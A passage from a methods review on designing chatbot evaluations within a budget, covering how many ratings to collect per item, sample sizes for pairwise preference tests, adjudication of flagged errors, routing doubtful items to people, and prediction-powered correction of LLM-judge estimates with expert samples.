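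With one response of each kind, even the perfect model seems to be wrong by more than a point, and the flawed model looks almost as good. Collecting more ratings per comment widens the gap between the two models' measured errors, while adding comments only makes each measurement more precise. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the comments on which each model came closer to people's mean rating, having more comments with fewer ratings of each worked better.

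Their simulation treated all ratings as independent, although in practice the same person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed this assumption by resampling real datasets that record who gave each rating. In one dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. They tested only certain budgets, so the real increase could be between twofold and tenfold.

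The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure. In one dataset, people from 21 countries had rated texts for offensiveness. A total of 1,000 ratings, with 100 per text, was enough to detect a difference in average distance. Detecting a difference in recall, calculated from the most common label for each text, took 5,000 ratings, with one per text. Accuracy was also calculated from the most common label, but the best number for it was 100 ratings per text.

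Some of these figures are extrapolations. The dataset with batches has only about five ratings per comment, so a simulation with 20 has to reuse the same people's ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect substitute for recruiting more people. The simulations support collecting many ratings when the spread of opinion matters, but are less reliable for deciding exactly how many.

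An evaluation of chatbots may need both approaches. To estimate how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose, organisers should have pharmacists check as many answers as possible, mostly once each. To find out how psychiatrists split on whether a reply needs a disclaimer, the organisers need many psychiatrists to judge the same replies.

### Preference tests that are too small

When people choose the better of two outputs, the number of judgements needed depends mainly on how close the two models are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximate number as

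n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the difference between the better model's win rate and 50%. With this many judgements, a test at the usual 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| Better model's true win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

The formula counts only judgements that pick a winner. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, detecting a 56% win rate takes about 1,100 comparisons instead of 731. At GDPval's $86 per comparison, 731 would cost about $63,000. With 200 decisive judgements, the test would miss the difference about 60% of the time.

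Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The sample included only pairs with at least 200 decisive judgements. For six of the pairs, the win rate was within ten percentage points of 50%, and a typical one of these would have needed about 500 judgements. In a similar comparison of models that write code, 41% of pairs were this close.

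A non-significant result from a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. To show that they are, organisers need a narrow range of plausible win rates. If a test finds a win rate of 50%, they need about 1,070 judgements to get a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 53%.

Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and using it to calculate the full sample size. But a pilot this small gives a very rough estimate. If one model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the calculated sample could be far too small or far too large. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter, such as a win rate of 55%, and budget for enough judgements to detect it.

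Lee also recommends using a fixed set of prompts when the budget is small, arguing that models' win rates are further from 50% on MT-Bench, which has such a set, than in Chatbot Arena. But in the paper's own figures, the median distance from 50% was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 percentage points) than in the Arena (32.1), and closely matched pairs of models were about equally common. Among pairs that appeared in both, win rates did vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, which should make results more stable. However, a fixed set may not represent what users ask.

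These sample sizes also assume that judgements are independent. Lee calculates that if every pair of judgements in a test had a correlation of 0.001, the test could not reliably detect a 55% win rate however many judgements were collected, because their shared error would not average out. Judgements of the same prompt in the Arena were almost uncorrelated, but that analysis did not cover repeated judgements by the same person. Three raters who each make 350 comparisons could easily share a preference for longer answers, which would correlate their judgements.

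Repeated judgements of the same task create a similar problem. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model come from only 220 tasks. If the comparisons were all independent, the smallest win rate that the test could reliably detect would be about 54%, leaving ties aside. If all nine comparisons on each task always had the same result, the 1,980 would count as only 220, and that figure would rise to about 61%. The experts often disagreed, so the true figure is in between. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more tasks would bring it closer to 54%, but OpenAI would have to pay professionals to create the extra tasks.

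## Combining procedures

Organisers can also get more from a budget by combining procedures, so that each step makes up for a known weakness of the one before. For example, an LLM judge is cheap enough to run on every answer that a chatbot gives about antibiotics. A pharmacist then checks the answers it flags, because some will be false alarms, and a random sample of the answers it passes, because it will miss some wrong doses. But every step costs money and can add its own mistakes.

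### Searching widely, then adjudicating

People who read a long answer once miss many errors, but may recognise an error when someone points it out. Organisers can therefore have several readers flag possible errors and an adjudicator decide which are real. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this on 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of these, they had told the chatbot to insert a factual error.

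They split each response into sections at the line breaks. Twenty first readers (eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers) marked the sections that contained errors. On 1,741 sections with claims, the readers split 402 times and agreed that there was an error only six times. GPT-5 then judged the sections as well, and 834 went to adjudication:

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
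|---|---|
| First readers disagreed | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge found an error | 389 |
| Nobody found the error that the chatbot was supposed to insert | 35 |
| First readers found an error and the LLM judge did not | 8 |

Medical experts and fact-checkers separately adjudicated all 834 sections. The medical experts, paid $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew and found errors in 692. The fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, had to look for a published source and found errors in 596. Cecil and Freedman then used each group's verdicts, and the sections on which the first readers had agreed, as a reference standard.

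| Rater | Recall and precision, by medical experts' verdicts | Recall and precision, by fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A single first reader | 21%, 87% | 20%, 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71%, 90% | 80%, 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs (median) | 67%, 82% | 74%, 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs (median) | 59%, 83% | 65%, 81% |

The first readers caught only about a fifth of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed, partly because the adjudicators counted more things as errors. The first readers' guidelines didn't require them to check references, but the medical experts could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Even so, the medical experts rated 35% of the disputed material as containing a major error before they saw anyone else's comments.

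Among the first readers, the medical experts had the lowest recall despite their expertise. Measured against the medical adjudicators' verdicts, their recall was 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections, but one possible reason for the gap is that the researchers and students had to find at least one source for every response, whereas the medical experts could rely on memory.

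Without adjudication, the LLM judge would have looked useless. Its precision was 2% when measured only against sections on which the first readers agreed, because they had passed nearly everything it flagged.

### Why the tested judge scores too well

The original GPT-5 run has an advantage in the table because its findings helped determine what the adjudicators saw. Suppose a set of responses contains 100 errors. Judge A finds 60 and the human readers find 20, ten of which A also found. The adjudicators confirm all 70, and these become the reference standard. A's measured recall is 60 out of 70, or 86%, although its true recall is 60%. Judge B, which took no part in the search, also finds 60 errors, but nobody had nominated 15 of them. B's measured recall is 45 out of 70, or 64%, and the other 15 errors it found count as false alarms.

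The new runs in the table are in B's position, and their recall and precision are both lower. GPT-5 probably still benefits, because a new run tends to find the same errors as the original. Someone comparing several LLM judges should therefore let either all of them or none of them nominate errors.

None of these figures includes errors that everyone missed, and the 35 sections where an inserted error went undetected suggest there were some. Cecil and Freedman could have estimated how many by sending the adjudicators a random sample of sections that nobody had flagged. This would also have shown how often adjudicators find errors in ordinary text, as opposed to disputed sections, where they had reason to expect errors.

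### How far to trust the adjudicators

Two medical experts judged 114 of the disputed sections. Both found an error in 90, both found none in two, and they disagreed on 22. They agreed on 81% of the sections, barely above the roughly 80% expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.05). The fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the 203 sections that two of them judged.

The comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. The medical experts judged each section alone before reading the comments of the first readers and the LLM judge. At first, they found errors in 65% of cases, saw no error in 22%, and said they would need to do research in another 12%. After reading the comments, they found errors in 85%, including nearly all the cases that had needed research and about a third of those where they had seen no error.

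The form made this more likely. Experts had to assume that the comments were correct, so their revised verdicts partly show what would follow if the comments were true. Experts also saw this question only if they had not already found an error. They could go back and change earlier answers, but the procedure was much better suited to adding errors than to removing them. Readers commented only on sections they thought were wrong, so nobody argued that a section was right.

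The fact-checkers also saw the comments but had to compare them with a source, which may be why they confirmed fewer errors. Organisers can measure the influence of comments by adding some false comments and counting how many the adjudicators endorse.

Cecil and Freedman also applied the method to MedExpert, an existing set of expert-annotated medical answers. The LLM judge found 65 possible errors in sections labelled correct, and medical adjudicators confirmed 51 of them. Some were errors the original annotators weren't looking for, such as how to categorise a cheese, but others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis (a prenatal test).

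### Adjudicating only large disagreements

It takes less work to have two raters score everything and discuss only the items on which their scores are far apart. Ariel and Laban (2026) did this in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a study of chatbots that offer sympathy instead of practical help. They both scored 4,134 responses from 0 (no problem) to 3, and discussed any on which they differed by two points or more.

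Like any rule based on disagreement, this one misses errors that both raters overlooked. It can also miss disagreements that affect the result. Ariel and Laban counted a response as a failure if its average score was at least 2. When one rater gives 1 and the other gives 2, they disagree about whether the response failed, but the gap is too small to trigger a discussion and the average of 1.5 counts as a pass. Adjudicating every item whose scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off would solve this second problem.

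Some conflicts have no clear answer for an adjudicator to find. For *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians independently judged how urgently each of 667 patients needed care, and were substantially divided on 217. GPT-5.4 then adjudicated these cases after being shown the physicians' ratings. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases thought that GPT-5.4 had described the uncertainty well in all of them, but agreed with its verdict in only ten and with the panel's median in six. An adjudicator can evidently describe a disagreement well without being able to settle it. *AcuityBench* leaves the 217 cases out of its accuracy test and uses them to study uncertainty instead, which is more honest than forcing a single answer.

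### Sending people only the doubtful items

Adjudicating 834 sections is expensive. If cheap raters are usually right when they are confident, organisers can accept those verdicts and pay people to judge only the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

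An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Jain and colleagues took its most common verdict and measured confidence by the share of runs that gave it. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of people recruited online.

| Method | Sentences decided by people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 1,918 | 80.6% |
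| AI alone | 0 | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on low-confidence sentences | 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and quotations | 280 | 91.3% |

The combination works because people did better than the AI on the 280 doubtful sentences (71.3% against 60.5%), although they did worse overall. The 62% threshold gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so a threshold fixed in advance might do slightly worse. Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also come from practice, because people could take part in more than one round.

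The trial did not give each method the same resources, but its figures allow a rough comparison. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and people made about 25 ratings an hour. At that rate, people would need around 420 hours to judge every sentence and around 60 to judge only the 280 doubtful ones. The combination was therefore more accurate than people alone and took less human time, though this leaves out the cost of running the AI. Those 60 hours added about 30 correct verdicts to the AI's total, or one for every two hours of work. Two hours may be worth spending to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a wrong film date.

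The threshold also limits how accurate the combination can be. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no human rater could correct them. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Using disagreement between models

Instead of one model's confidence, organisers can use disagreement between several models to find the items that most need an expert. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, did so to improve a codebook, a written guide to labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Six models from different companies used an early version of the guide to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement about each remark as

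D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

Two education experts then each labelled 60 contested remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the labels and explanations to revise the guide. In two other versions of the procedure, the experts edited the model's proposed revisions or answered its questions about unclear rules. Finally, the six original models applied each guide to 4,032 new remarks that the experts had labelled.

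| Guide | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled contested remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of regular work | 57.8% |

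Three hours of labelling improved the guide more than six months of regular revision, but the comparison overstates the time saved because the experts did the labelling after those six months, when they already understood the difficult cases. They had also written their own version gradually while studying the data, and a guide that helps people understand a subject may not be the best guide for a language model.

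The main experiment also doesn't show that disagreement was the right way to choose the remarks. To test that, other experts would have to label and explain 120 randomly chosen remarks. The revised guide did improve accuracy most on the labels that the models had disagreed about most, which is some indirect support. The results also suggest that how experts contribute matters a great deal, since it helped when they judged the cases afresh but hardly helped when they edited the model's proposals.

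### Errors that all the cheap raters share

Referring items for review only when models disagree misses any error that every model makes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

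The models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of these verdicts were wrong. If organisers sent the remaining 681 items to experts who never made a mistake, the 29 errors would still remain. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but the same procedure would also miss a misconception about a drug dose if all the models shared it.

Organisers can check for errors that all the models share by also sending experts a random sample of the items on which the models agree. If the models are wrong on 5% of these items, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Estimating the error rate requires a larger sample.

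### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

A random sample can also correct the overall error rate. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Organisers have a cheap rater label a large set of outputs. They then draw a random sample from the same source, have both the cheap rater and experts label it, and use the difference to correct the result for the large set:

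corrected rate = cheap rate on the large set + (expert rate on the sample − cheap rate on the sample)

Suppose an LLM judge flags 12% of 2,000 chatbot answers as wrong. On a further 200 answers drawn at random, experts flag 20% and the judge flags 11%. The judge's rate is 9 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is

12% + (20% − 11%) = 21%

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance, which can be written as

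p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's flag rate, n is the size of the large set, m is the size of the sample, d is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, and b is the difference between their flag rates. Suppose that of the 40 answers the experts flagged, the judge caught 18 and missed 22, and that it also flagged 4 sound answers. Then d is 26/200, or 13%, and the variance is

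0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000 + (0.13 − 0.09²) / 200 ≈ 0.00066

The square root is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone, 2,000 answers | 12% | ±1.4 points, but biased |
| Experts alone, 200 answers | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Corrected estimate | 21% | ±5.0 points |
| Corrected estimate, tuned | 20.6% | ±4.7 points |

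Correcting the judge's bias is the main benefit for anyone who would otherwise have relied on the judge alone. Someone who already has the 200 expert labels gains little, because all the judge's labels together add about as much precision as 42 more expert labels would.

The tuned version gives a less informative judge less influence. It starts from the experts' 20% and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two rates, in this case 0.63 × (12% − 11%). Chen and colleagues recommend this version. With the best weight, a poor judge improves the estimate only a little but does not make it worse.

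They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbots. In several of these tests, the range of plausible win rates calculated from the LLM judge alone never included the true rate. The tuned correction gave sound ranges, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The 41 to 49 human verdicts used for each range would have given one about 24 to 26 points wide on their own, so adding the judges' labels did not visibly help. These judges were weak, and some did little better than guessing.

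### When the correction saves money

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) compares such combinations with expert labels alone at the same total cost. For yes-or-no verdicts, the untuned correction helps only if the judge's rate of disagreement with experts is below the variance of the experts' verdicts by at least a small margin, to cover the cost of the cheap labels. If experts flag 20% of answers, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a judge that disagrees with them on 13% of answers narrowly meets this condition.

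The requirement is much stricter when errors are rare. If experts flag 5% of answers, the variance of their labels is 0.0475. A judge that matches the experts on 95% of answers disagrees too often to be useful, because passing every answer would achieve the same 95%.

Suppose experts flag 20% of answers and an expert label costs 100 times as much as an LLM label. If the LLM judge disagrees with experts on 13% of answers, then by the formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the judge should label every answer and experts should check 21% of them. This lowers the variance of the estimate by only 11% compared with spending the same budget on expert labels alone. If the judge disagrees on 4% of answers, experts need to check only 6%, and the variance falls by 66%.

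*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no statistical correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model under evaluation. This seriously limits developers who want to evaluate their strongest model.

Organisers can improve on a plain random sample by sending experts more of the difficult answers. To keep the estimate unbiased, they have to divide each correction by the answer's chance of being chosen. For example, if contested answers have a 50% chance and uncontested ones a 5% chance, a missed error counts twice in the first group and 20 times in the second, because it also represents answers that nobody checked. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this works best when the judge is much more reliable on some answers than on others. Every answer must have some chance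 of reaching an expert, or errors that all the models share will stay hidden.

All these calculations require the sample to come from the same source as the large set and the judge to use the same instructions on both. If the chatbot's users or style change, the correction may no longer apply. Organisers who use earlier results to choose the next items need special versions of the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results.

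The method also relies on the experts' labels being correct. If the experts miss half of the errors and raise no false alarms, the 20% error rate they find is really 40%, and the corrected 21% is far too low. Medical experts who read as quickly as the first readers in Cecil and Freedman's study would therefore be a poor choice to label the sample. The method also corrects only the average. It gives an estimate of about 420 wrong answers among the 2,000 but doesn't identify them, so it can't replace adjudication when every wrong dose has to be found.

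### When combining helps

An example shows what a sequence of steps needs to work. Suppose 100 of 2,000 sentences are wrong. An LLM judge finds 60 of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences. A human reader finds 30 of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones. A pharmacist then checks every sentence that either flagged, and is right 95% of the time.

| Situation | Errors confirmed | Correct sentences rejected |
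|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 60 | 95 |
| Judge and reader err independently, and the pharmacist can verify | 68 | 7 |
| Reader finds only errors that the judge also finds | 57 | 7 |
| Pharmacist can't verify, and endorses 80% of all flags | 58 | 119 |

The reader is worth paying only if he finds some errors that the judge misses. A second LLM judge may add less than its accuracy suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single model was as accurate as the vote of all nine on one dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points more accurate on two others, with a ninth as many judgements. Organisers would have to know in advance which model was best, but they could find out using a small set of expert labels.

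The reader should also reach a verdict before seeing the AI judge's, or he may repeat its mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate where the AI was right but significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, even this help made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The help given to beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

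The last row of the table shows why the final step matters most. A pharmacist who endorses most flags without being able to check them rejects more correct sentences than the LLM judge would alone. She needs a leaflet, time to read it and permission to disagree with the comments.

There is little direct evidence on whether such combinations are worth their cost. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Cecil and Freedman gave the combination and its parts equal budgets. If the first readers in Cecil and Freedman's study had missed errors independently, five of them together would have found about 69% of the confirmed errors, nearly as many as the LLM judge. Their misses were probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower. A fair trial would plant errors in a set of answers, give each procedure the same budget, and count the errors it finds and the correct sentences it rejects.
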